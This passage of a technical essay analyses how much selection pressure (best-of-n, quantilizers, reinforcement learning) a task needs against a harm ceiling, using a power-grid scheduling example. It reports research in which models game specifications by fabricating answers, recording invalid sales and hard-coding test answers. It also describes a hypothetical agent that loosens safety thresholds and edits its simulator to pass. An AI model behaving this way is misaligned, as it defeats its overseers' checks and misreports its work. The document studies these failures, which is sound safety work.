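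The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines, which is too generous given the comparison with imitation. The results also don't follow the theory, because the quantilizers did best with the hopping robot, where they had no guarantee. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, since its unrecorded part could only be a loss.

One reason may be that leaning forward and moving well were correlated in the human demonstrations, so picking the episodes with the most lean also picked good ones. For that task, a worst-case budget below 6.64 bits would have ruled out the only setting that helped much. The quantilizers were also neural networks that only approximated a real quantilizer, and in the car and pinball tasks the strictest ones had fewer than ten episodes to learn from. Poor results could therefore come from too little data rather than harmful selection.

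### How often models exploit flawed specifications

More recent tests use language models that companies have trained much harder. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tasks in which a model can score well in a way the designers didn't intend. In one, a file that should describe part of the work is empty, and the model can pass by making up an answer. In another, the model can reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales. Every frontier model they tested exploited the specification at least some of the time in most of the tasks.

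They also compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which is close to measuring a real multiplier. The rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170%, or a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The average increase was 43% in non-coding tasks and 301%, or about fourfold, in coding tasks. A cap of 2 bits would allow a fourfold increase in the worst case.

But the grid operator can't conclude that training multiplies harm by only four. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues didn't report how many bits separated each trained model from its base, so the increase can't be compared with the corresponding 2^b. The starting rates were also far too high to show how much a rare harm could grow. A behaviour that already occurs 20% of the time can become at most five times as common, while a one-in-a-billion harm could become a million times as common or more. Some of the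 increase also came from improved ability, because before the extra training the models had trouble with the more complicated tasks and couldn't get far enough to cheat.

Increasing a model's reasoning effort had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both settings exploited specifications more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one task in which more reasoning reduced the rate. The multiplier for a single model can therefore be above 1 on some tasks and below 1 on others.

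The choice of denominator also matters. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines the cheating rate as the share of cheats among solutions that pass the visible tests. If the denominator were all solutions, a model that failed every test would appear perfectly honest. The definition of p0 likewise covers only outputs that pass the formal check. An operator who divided by all outputs before and after training could mistake a rising pass rate for a rising tendency to cheat.

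*SpecBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring the specification gap by comparing coding agents' results on visible tests with their results on hidden tests of how the program's features work together. Agents passed the visible tests at similar rates, but the gap between the two results grew as tasks became more complex. Some agents built features that didn't work together, and others stored the test answers in a lookup table. Harm measured on simple tasks could therefore underestimate the harm on complex ones, even with the same amount of selection.

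All of these tests check for exploits that their designers could recognise, and in many of them the designers made sure that an exploit would score well. They are good evidence that selecting for high scores often selects for harm too when exploits score well. But the grid operator can't use them to determine whether the cheapest schedules are also the dangerous ones, because that depends on how its cost score treats stations that respond quickly to voltage.

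## How many bits does a task need?

If a task simply succeeds or fails, the argument that gave the harm ceiling also gives the minimum number of bits the task needs. A cap of b bits can multiply the total probability of good outputs, like that of harmful ones, by at most 2^b. That total starts at the base success rate s, so to succeed with probability t, a system needs:

b ≥ log2(t/s)

In the grid example, s is 1%. A scheduler that always issues a good schedule needs at least log2(100), or 6.64 bits, and one that does so 95% of the time needs at least log2(95), or 6.57 bits. These minimums apply to every method, including further training.

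### Converting draws into bits

The simplest way to succeed every time is to draw checked schedules until one is good enough, which takes 100 draws on average. Every good schedule becomes exactly 100 times as likely, so the cap and the KL divergence are both 6.64 bits. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no other distribution that always succeeds is as close to the base in KL divergence.

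Best-of-n fixes the number of draws instead. All n draws fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so for 95% success we need:

0.99^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298

The cap for best-of-298 is log2(298), or 8.22 bits. The standard formula gives a KL divergence of ln(298) − 297/298, which is 4.70 nats or 6.78 bits. As with best-of-10, the cap is higher because only outputs at the very top of the ranking have their probability multiplied by the full factor of 298.

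Both figures are higher than they need to be. On average, 298 draws contain about three good schedules, and best-of-n picks the cheapest of them, which uses bits without making success more likely. A system that stopped at the first good schedule, or gave up after 298 draws, would succeed just as often, but would make each good schedule only 95 times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-298 does the same if its score records only pass or fail and it breaks ties at random. This is another case where the KL formula, which Beirami and colleagues proved is an upper bound, gives too high a value.

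| Method (s = 1%) | Success | Cap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw until one succeeds | 100% | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Draw until one succeeds, at most 298 times | 95% | 6.57 | 6.03 |
| Best-of-298, ranked by cost | 95% | 8.22 | 6.78 |

The middle row gives the minimum for 95% success in both units. The two values are close because success is common after selection and not very rare before it. For a one-in-a-billion harm, the two units gave very different values.

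### Situations of unequal difficulty

A base success rate of 1% could mean a 1% chance per draw in every situation, or a 2% chance on mild evenings and almost none on stormy ones. The task needs more bits in the second case.

This effect can be large in language models. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in n attempts, and found that it kept growing as n increased over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model solved 15.9% of the issues with a single attempt and 56% with 250. If every issue had been equally hard, the model would have solved 99% of them with 27 attempts.

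The average failure rate often follows a power law in n, which is odd because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by the number of very hard problems. Let p be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. The easy problems are solved within a few attempts, and the problems still unsolved have smaller and smaller p. If the density of p across problems behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, the average failure rate eventually falls like n^(−a). They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies that the density has this shape near zero.

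An operator therefore eventually needs 1/a more bits each time they halve the failure rate. The table compares three ways an average success rate of 1% could be spread across situations.

| Chance of success per draw | n for 95% success | Cap (bits) | Extra bits to halve the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every situation | 298 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2% (a = 1) | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 |
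| Bunched near zero, up to 3% (a = ½) | 10,500 | 13.4 | 2 |

If one situation in ten has no good schedule under the base distribution, no number of bits reaches 95%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses data that come close to this case. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, at least one of ten tries would succeed 96% of the time. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

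Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation also covers an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests, the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts they allowed, so there was no tail of nearly impossible cases.

The tail is hard to measure directly. With 100 draws per situation, an operator can't distinguish a success rate of one in 1,000 from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the whole distribution of p, requiring that the share of problems below the measurable limit match the share with no successes. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit. But *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this kind of binned fit is biased downwards, which would make a task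 appear to need more bits than it does.

### Measuring the curve

Ordinary performance is much easier to measure than p0. If 100 of 10,000 schedules are good, the 95% interval for s is about 0.81% to 1.22%, and always succeeding takes between 6.4 and 6.9 bits. If only 1 of 100 schedules is good, the requirement could be anywhere from 4.2 to 12 bits.

For tasks with degrees of success, an operator can measure a curve of performance against bits. The operator first chooses a representative set of situations and draws M checked schedules for each. Each schedule then gets the cost score that the system will select by and a separate rating from the best judge available, such as a slow simulation or an expert panel. The rating has to be separate because a curve that used the cost score to measure performance would keep rising as bits increased.

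There's no need to run best-of-n again for every n. Sort the M schedules for one situation from the lowest score to the highest. In a random group of n, the schedule in position i wins if the group contains it and its other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 schedules below it. Writing C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y items from x, this has probability:

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

With five schedules and n = 2, for example, the probabilities from lowest to highest are 0, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average of the judge's ratings, weighted by these probabilities, is an unbiased estimate of performance under best-of-2. For a quantilizer, the operator averages the ratings of the top fraction q.

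Finally, the operator averages over situations, plots the result against log2(n) or log2(1/q), and reads off the smallest number of bits that meets the requirement. Error bars should come from resampling whole situations, since a thousand schedules for one evening are weak evidence about other evenings. A cautious operator would choose the smallest number of bits at which the lower error bar meets the requirement. M should be several times the largest n on the plot, because at n = M the estimate for each situation depends on a single schedule.

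### Tasks with degrees of success

Some tasks only require an improvement on the base distribution. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n beats a random base output at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and comes close to that limit when ties are rare. Best-of-10 uses 3.32 bits and would therefore give the grid a schedule that scores better than a randomly chosen human one about 91% of the time. Only about 10% of the best-of-10 schedules would meet the grid's actual standard, so the wording of a requirement can change the number of bits a task needs by several.

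If the requirement is an average level of quality, the minimum number of bits depends on how quality varies under the base distribution. Suppose it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that a system whose KL divergence is K nats then has an average gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing over t gives a limit of σ·√(2K). A gain of g standard deviations therefore needs at least g²/2 nats, which is 0.7 bits for one standard deviation, 2.9 for two and 6.5 for three.

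That minimum assumes selection by true quality. Real systems select by a proxy, and too much selection can make true quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model standing in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected by the small models' scores, and rated the results with the large one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the true reward under best-of-n followed:

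R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), and beyond that point more selection does harm. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 1/4. The true reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about best-of-147. Best-of-7 already reaches 0.77, so the first 2.8 bits of the cap provide over three-quarters of the possible gain. An operator who uses the next 4.4 bits to reach the peak accepts a large increase in harm risk for the rest of the gain.

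Training the proxy on more data moves the peak only slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that M comparisons can't support a gain above roughly σ·√(2·ln(pM)), where p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Their theory implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits). In their experiments, the best gain closely followed the square root of log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

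### Where more selection stops helping

The peak doesn't have to come from a fitted formula. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a method called HedgeTune that finds it from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1. If r(u) is the true quality at rank u, the average under best-of-n is the integral of r(u)·n·u^(n−1). Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition for the best n:

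∫ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

The middle factor is negative below the rank e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n a little moves probability from the lower ranks to roughly the top 1/n. At the best n, this move does not change average quality.

The method assumes there is only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average true reward has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too broad. Suppose schedules are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Success under best-of-n then rises from 45% at n = 1 to 75% at n = 4, falls to 1.6% at n = 100, and climbs to almost 100% at n = 100,000. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. An operator should check that the measured curve does this before trusting a single solution.

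Selecting less sharply can also help. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and picks one at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. In a synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy was inaccurate only for the top 5% of responses. From about n = 50, well-tuned soft selection gave a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning also requires true scores, but only once.

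Another approach lowers the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on grade-school maths problems kept improving with this approach as n grew, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case in which the loss from uncorrected best-of-n grows with the square root of n times the reward model's error.

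A robotics experiment comes closer to the grid's problem because it measured both safety and task success. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 actions at a time and used a simulator to choose among them. They deliberately added errors to the simulator, such as 10 cm of noise in object positions.

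| Simulator, all 60 tasks | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best-of-75, flawed simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best-of-75, perfect simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, then, selection helped even with flawed simulators, but it did worse in some groups of tasks. In one group, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. That group had only 50 episodes at each setting, and Khattar and colleagues picked it because it showed the effect.

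Their stronger evidence comes from replaying saved decisions with a filter that rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With position noise, the number of decisions in which an unsafe action passed the filter and was chosen rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No rule based on the simulator's predictions could have caught these actions. The increase was about 1.7-fold, much less than the 15-fold increase a worst-case calculation would allow. However, randomly added errors may be less dangerous than the gaps in a real specification.

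### Wrong answers that pass

Drawing until one schedule succeeds assumes that the system can recognise success. The formal check covers safety, so a separate test has to decide whether a schedule does the task well enough, and that test may accept bad schedules. Let τ be the share of good schedules it accepts and f the share of bad ones. However many schedules the system draws, the share of accepted schedules that are good stays at:

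τs / (τs + f(1 − s))

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this share is a ceiling on the success rate, because drawing again doesn't make the test more accurate. When the base success rate is low, the ceiling is very sensitive to f. The table uses s = 1% and assumes that the test accepts every good schedule.

| Bad schedules the test accepts | Success with 298 draws | Success with unlimited draws |
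|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 91.2% | 95.3% |
| 0.1% | 87.6% | 91.0% |
| 1% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

A grid operator who wants 95% success would need a test that wrongly accepts no more than about one bad schedule in 1,900. Iyengar proves that the loss from wrong acceptances is at most n·f, so a flawed test does much less damage when n is small. At f = 0.1%, best-of-10 loses less than one percentage point. A proof checker can remove the ceiling, but only if people can write down exactly what counts as success.

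Stroebl and colleagues also considered the damage a wrong answer can do. They assigned a reward of 1 to a correct program and a penalty of up to 8 to one that passed the basic tests but failed a more thorough set. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and sometimes zero, even if attempts were free.

For a single problem, let π be the share of passing answers that are right and c the penalty for a wrong one. The expected reward is the chance that at least one answer passes, multiplied by π − c(1 − π). More attempts therefore always help if π is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for a penalty of 4, and always hurt if π is below it. A moderate number of attempts is best only when problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems get a passing answer early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong.

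Later work complicates the advice to use a stronger model. Stroebl and colleagues found that answers that pass the tests are more often wrong when they come from weaker models, so some weak models could never match one attempt by GPT-4o. Iyengar found that the share of wrong answers that pass rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on the HumanEval programming benchmark. Both findings hold because a strong model's mistakes are subtler, but it makes few of them. An operator who upgrades the base model has to measure f again.

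Adding judges doesn't reliably help either. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements made the system 5% more likely to accept a wrong answer and under 3% more likely to accept a right one. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judgements raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

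Iyengar combines these effects in a method for choosing n from a small pilot, usually 32 labelled attempts per problem. Its choices came within 0.8 points of the best possible in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. The method can choose well without predicting success rates accurately, because it mainly has to rank the options correctly. On MATH, its largest errors in predicting the success rate averaged 11.1 points. It could help a grid operator choose between two designs, but an operator who must guarantee 95% success would still have to measure the chosen design directly.

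### Does reinforcement learning need fewer bits?

Reinforcement learning changes the model so that it produces high-scoring outputs without drawing many candidates each time. This saves computing time, but the task still needs at least log2(t/s) bits.

In theory, ideal reinforcement learning would need almost the same KL divergence as best-of-n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared the two at equal KL divergence and found them nearly identical when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs. If "ideal" means achieving the best average rank for a given KL divergence, the table shows what each method needs to beat a random base output 91% of the time.

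| Method | Cap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 3.32 | 2.02 |
| Ideal reinforcement learning | 3.46 | 2.02 |
| Quantilizer, q = 2/11 | 2.46 | 2.46 |

The quantilizer has the lowest cap because it gives no extra weight to the extreme top of the ranking. Its cap is 0.86 bits lower, which is useful because the grid's harm ceiling is a cap.

Actual training is less efficient than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gain, although it reached a higher peak in true reward. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because a model can change in many ways unrelated to the score.

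One such change is that the system collapses onto a few answers. A pass-or-fail reward is the same whether the system uses all the good schedules or repeats one of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* examines why training tends towards repetition. Suppose the good 1% consists of 10,000 equally likely schedules. Using all of them takes 6.64 bits. Always issuing the same one makes it a million times as likely, which takes 19.9 bits for the same success rate. If that schedule is harmful, the system causes the harm every time.

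Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report a more favourable result in *RL's Razor*. Among the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those with a low KL divergence from the original model. In their comparison, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, can move the model much further. Together, these studies suggest that reinforcement learning usually needs fewer bits than supervised fine-tuning but more than best-of-n.

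Researchers also disagree about whether this training finds anything the base model couldn't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models already solve the problems used to test trained models if they get 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is 7 to 10 bits of best-of-n. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a base model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, but reached 100% success after training in stages. By the 3/n rule, the base model's average success rate was probably below 0.023%, so the trained model must be at least 12 bits from it. Training can therefore reach results that are impractical to find by sampling, but this takes many bits.

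### A stronger base model

Each doubling of s lowers the requirement by one bit. If a better imitation of human schedulers raised s from 1% to 10%, the requirement for always succeeding would fall from 6.64 bits to 3.32. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that this probability of good answers, which it calls coverage, determines whether best-of-n and further training can succeed. Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of training progress, can be a poor predictor of coverage. Anyone choosing between base models for a limited budget should therefore compare their measured success rates.

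Average success isn't always enough for that comparison. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. If a task required 65% success with 64 attempts, the original model would be the better base.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily tolerate more selection. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger model started with a higher true reward and gained less from selection. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, which suggests that the peak depended mostly on the reward model's flaws.

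The operator also has to measure p0 again for the new base model. If training made good schedules and harmful schedules each ten times as common, the task would need 3.32 fewer bits, but the harm ceiling would fall by the same amount.

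## What if the task needs more bits than the harm limit allows?

An operator can respect both limits only if the task's minimum number of bits is no higher than the harm ceiling. For a system that has to succeed every time, this means:

log2(1/s) ≤ log2(T / (N·p0))

Removing the logarithms and rearranging gives:

p0/s ≤ T/N

The left side is the number of harmful outputs for each good one in the base distribution, and the right side is the harm tolerated per decision. The grid's base distribution has one harmful schedule for every 10 million good ones, but the operator tolerates only one per 100 million decisions, so the condition fails by a factor of ten. The task needs 6.64 bits and the harm limit allows 3.32, so the operator is 3.32 bits short.

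In the worst case, every harmful schedule also counts as good. A system that always issued a good schedule would then have about a 10% chance of causing a blackout over the deployment. If the operator kept to 3.32 bits, the chance of a blackout would be at most 1%, but no more than 10% of the schedules the system issued would be good.

### Closing the gap

Each change in the table would make up the whole shortfall by itself.

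| Remedy | Change needed in the grid example |
|---|---|
| Better base model | s rises from 1% to 10% and p0 stays the same |
| Fuller specification | New rules reject 90% of the harmful schedules that now pass, and no good ones |
| Fewer decisions | N falls to 100,000, with p0 and s unchanged |
| Human review | Reviewers catch 90% of all harmful schedules |
| Smaller stakes | A blackout does a tenth of the damage, so the operator tolerates ten times the probability |
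| Lower target | Only one schedule in ten has to be good |

Smaller changes can add up to the same total. If a new model doubled s, a new rule caught half of the harmful schedules, and reviewers caught 60% of the rest, the operator would gain 1, 1 and 1.32 bits, or 3.32 bits in all.

**A better base model** may raise p0 as well as s. For example, training on records from the human schedulers whose schedules cost the least would raise both if they save money by switching off fast-responding stations.

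**A fuller specification** has a similar problem, because a new rule can reject good schedules along with harmful ones. A rule that rejects 90% of the harmful schedules and half of the good ones lowers p0/s only fivefold, which leaves the operator one bit short. A better check can still achieve things that limited selection can't. In one robot task that Khattar and colleagues tested, placing a frying pan, safe completion stayed near zero when the simulator had noisy object positions but reached 100% with a perfect simulator.

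In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) doubt that people can specify everything that matters. They describe a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. People can patch each such failure once they find it, but there are too many to list in advance.

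Marklund and colleagues' main theorem puts a lower limit on the information a safe objective must contain. The limit is a KL divergence divided by a capable agent's highest probability of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. If the KL divergence were 2.3 bits and that probability one in a billion, the objective would need at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. They expect far more, perhaps billions of terabytes, because describing a single safe outcome could take terabytes. But the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. It also applies to objectives that a very capable agent maximizes without limit. The grid operator needs only a rule that catches most of the remaining blackouts, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

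**Fewer decisions** could mean using the AI for only some schedules and drawing the rest from the base distribution. If the AI always issued a good schedule when used, the operator could use it for one schedule in eleven without exceeding the 1% tolerance. Then 10% of all schedules would be good, the same as with a cap of 3.32 bits on every schedule, so this helps only if the AI handles the schedules where quality matters most.

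**Human review** has to cover nearly every schedule unless reviewers know where the danger is. Perfect review of a random half of the schedules adds one bit, and perfect review of a random tenth adds only 0.15 bits. If all the harm fell on the 10,000 schedules issued during storms, catching 90% of the harmful ones would close the gap. The operator also needs something to replace a rejected schedule. Google DeepMind warns in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that doing nothing isn't always safe when a system is steering a process that needs constant adjustment. A fresh draw from the base distribution would work here, since it adds a harm rate of only p0.

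**Smaller stakes** help only if the total expected damage falls. Splitting the grid into ten regions with separate schedules would make each blackout a tenth as large but require ten times as many decisions. If each regional schedule had the same base harm rate as a national one, the expected loss would not change. MIRI describes a variant of Taylor's method called targeted impact, which requires low impact only within a chosen domain. To use this on the grid, someone would have to know which domain contained the missing rule.

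**A lower target** may be the easiest remedy if the original was stricter than necessary. An operator who only wants to beat a typical human schedule can do so about 91% of the time with best-of-10.

### Dividing one allowance among unequal decisions

Selection is worth more on some decisions than on others, so a uniform cap can waste part of the harm allowance. Suppose decision i gains g_i for each bit and has a base harm rate of p_i. If the operator gives it a part a_i of the total allowance A, it can use log2(a_i/p_i) bits, and its gain is:

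g_i·log2(a_i/p_i)

The value of slightly more allowance is the slope of this gain, g_i/(a_i·ln 2). If one decision had a higher slope than another, moving some allowance to it would raise the total gain. At the best split, all the slopes are therefore equal, which makes each part proportional to g_i:

a_i = A·g_i / (g_1 + g_2 + …)

The base harm rate doesn't affect a decision's share of the allowance, so a riskier decision gets the same share as a safer one with the same gain per bit. But that share covers fewer bits for the riskier decision.

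For example, each bit might save €300 on a calm evening, when the base harm rate is one in a billion, and €100 on a stormy night, when the rate is four in a billion. If the operator allows a harm probability of 20 in a billion for the two schedules together, the best split gives 15 in a billion to the evening and 5 in a billion to the night.

| Way of dividing the allowance | Calm evening (bits) | Stormy night (bits) | Total gain |
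|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of bits | 2.00 | 2.00 | €800 |
| Same harm probability | 3.32 | 1.32 | €1,129 |
| In proportion to gain per bit | 3.91 | 0.32 | €1,204 |

All three rows have the same worst-case harm, but the gain in the last row is 50% larger than in the first. This advantage nearly disappears if the decisions with the most to gain are also the most dangerous, because a uniform cap is then close to the best split.

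If a decision's share is too small to cover even an unselected output, that decision gets zero bits and the others divide what remains. If the stormy night had a base harm rate of eight in a billion, it would use that much without any selection, leaving 12 in a billion, or 3.58 bits, for the evening.

The formula assumes that every bit adds the same gain. In a pass-or-fail task, however, doubling the cap doubles the success rate until success is certain. Each unit of harm allowance then adds v·s/p of expected value, where v is the value of a success and s and p are the decision's base rates of success and harm. The operator should start with the decision where this figure is highest and raise it to certain success before moving on to the next highest.

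Both rules need a separate harm rate for each kind of decision, so the operator might need 3 billion clean tests for calm evenings alone.

### Pricing harm instead of capping it

Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers doesn't need a harm tolerance. Let k be the average unrecorded cost of an output from the base distribution. A q-quantilizer can raise this cost to at most k/q. As Carey restates the result, its expected true value is at least:

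expected score − k/q

This holds if the unrecorded part can only be a loss. No other method that multiplies probabilities by at most 1/q can guarantee more, because the quantilizer gets the highest possible score under that cap, and the unrecorded loss might fall entirely on the outputs whose probabilities selection raises most.

An operator can use the guarantee to choose the number of bits. If each bit gains g and the harm costs H, then k is H·p0 and 1/q is 2^b. The guaranteed net value per decision is:

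g·b − H·p0·2^b

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of bits:

b = log2(g / (H·p0·ln 2))

If each bit gains €100, a blackout costs €10 billion and p0 is one in a billion, the base cost is €10 per schedule. The best factor is 100/(10 × 0.693), or 14.4, which is 3.85 bits. The guaranteed net value is then €241 per schedule, compared with €232 at the cap of 3.32 bits and −€336 at the 6.64 bits the task needs.

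The main argument for pricing is that a cap doesn't account for what selection gains. Under a 1% tolerance, a 0.99% chance of a blackout is acceptable and a 1.01% chance is not, however much money or reliability the extra selection would bring. A cap also implies an unstated price for harm. At €100 per bit, stopping at 3.32 bits is the best choice only if a blackout costs €14.4 billion. Stating the price lets people argue about it, and governments already put prices on serious harms. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, uses a "value of a statistical life" to weigh the costs of risks to people.

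But the answer depends heavily on the price assigned to a blackout. If it were €1 billion instead of €10 billion, the best budget would be 7.17 bits, more than the task needs, but the worst-case chance of a blackout over a million schedules would be about 14%. The result can be even more extreme for a pass-or-fail task, because each extra bit doubles both the expected benefit and the expected harm. If a good schedule were worth more than €1,000, using all 6.64 bits would be worthwhile even with a €10 billion blackout and a 10% worst-case chance of causing one over a million schedules.

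Pricing also puts no limit on the total risk, since N doesn't appear in the formula. With ten million schedules, the best budget is still 3.85 bits per schedule, but the worst-case chance of a €10 billion blackout rises from 1.4% to about 14%. The gains are also ten times as large, which is a reasonable justification if the operator can pay for the damage and recover, but a much weaker one for a catastrophe that nobody could compensate for or reverse.

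Underestimating the price is also worse than overestimating it. If the true expected harm were ten times the estimate, the operator would lose €966 per schedule compared with the best choice of bits. If it were a tenth of the estimate, the loss would be €202. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a similar problem with far lower stakes: choosing which files an AI agent should always keep in its context when every token has a price. It proves that a suitable cap on tokens limits the loss from underestimating the price. Without a cap, the worst-case loss grows without limit as the estimated price approaches zero.

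An operator can combine the price and the cap by calculating a budget from each and using the smaller. On the grid, this would be 3.32 bits. If each bit gained only €50, the price would lower the budget to 2.85 bits, while the cap alone would still allow 3.32.

### The performance objection

Some researchers think limits of this kind reduce performance too much to be practical. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that quantilizers and similar designs would have "a significant performance cost" because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and it doesn't expect the added safety to be worth the lost performance. This is a prediction, since the paper acknowledges that most methods for limiting optimization haven't been tested in frontier systems and calls for experiments to measure the trade-off.

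The grid example supports the objection, because a safe scheduler would produce good schedules only 10% of the time. But the alternatives have drawbacks too. The exception DeepMind mentions is a method that rewards each step for its short-term results and an overseer's approval, and ignores what happens later. Researchers have tested it in language-model agents. *MONA* (2025), which introduced the method, explains that agents trained this way won't learn strategies that people can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. It doesn't recommend the method for the systems of its time, because their potential for harm was still limited.

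Limiting selection can also improve performance when the score is flawed. Khattar and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-75 with soft best-of-75. The table gives the best soft settings they highlight for each kind of simulator error. Each result is based on 600 episodes.

| Simulator error | Safe completion, ordinary → soft | Safety violations, ordinary → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
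| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

The improvements were modest, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit of choosing among candidates. No single setting was best for both measures under every kind of error.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result they call Goldilocks' law. However little information people give about their goals, optimizing some proxy objective by some limited amount does better than an uninformed policy. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. It doesn't establish that the operator's own proxy is suitable or that the improvement is large enough for the task, so it can't close the grid's gap. Marklund and colleagues also agree that constraining an AI's capabilities limits its value, and suggest that the AI should keep learning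 what people want during deployment.

Another option is to restrict only suspicious outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The predictor does badly on unusual responses, so the method lowers a response's score based on the predictor's error. This avoids restricting all outputs equally, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum harm rate, because a harmful schedule may look ordinary.

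Gillen (2023) proposes deriving q from the reliability of the score in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. He objects to setting q from a limit on harm because we don't know how harmful each output would be or how much harm is too much. He starts instead with a limit on the score's average error for ordinary outputs, which engineers can estimate from examples not used in training. The system then chooses the distribution over outputs with the highest guaranteed true value, given that selection could multiply the average error by up to 1/q.

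In the simplest version, which Taylor worked out earlier, the average error is at most k and the best distribution is always a quantilizer. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is:

1 − q/2 − k/q

This is highest when q = √(2k). If k is 0.005, the best q is 0.1, or 3.32 bits. If a better score reduced k to 0.00005, the best q would be 0.01, or 6.64 bits. The system can therefore select harder as its score becomes more reliable, which partly answers the objection about performance.

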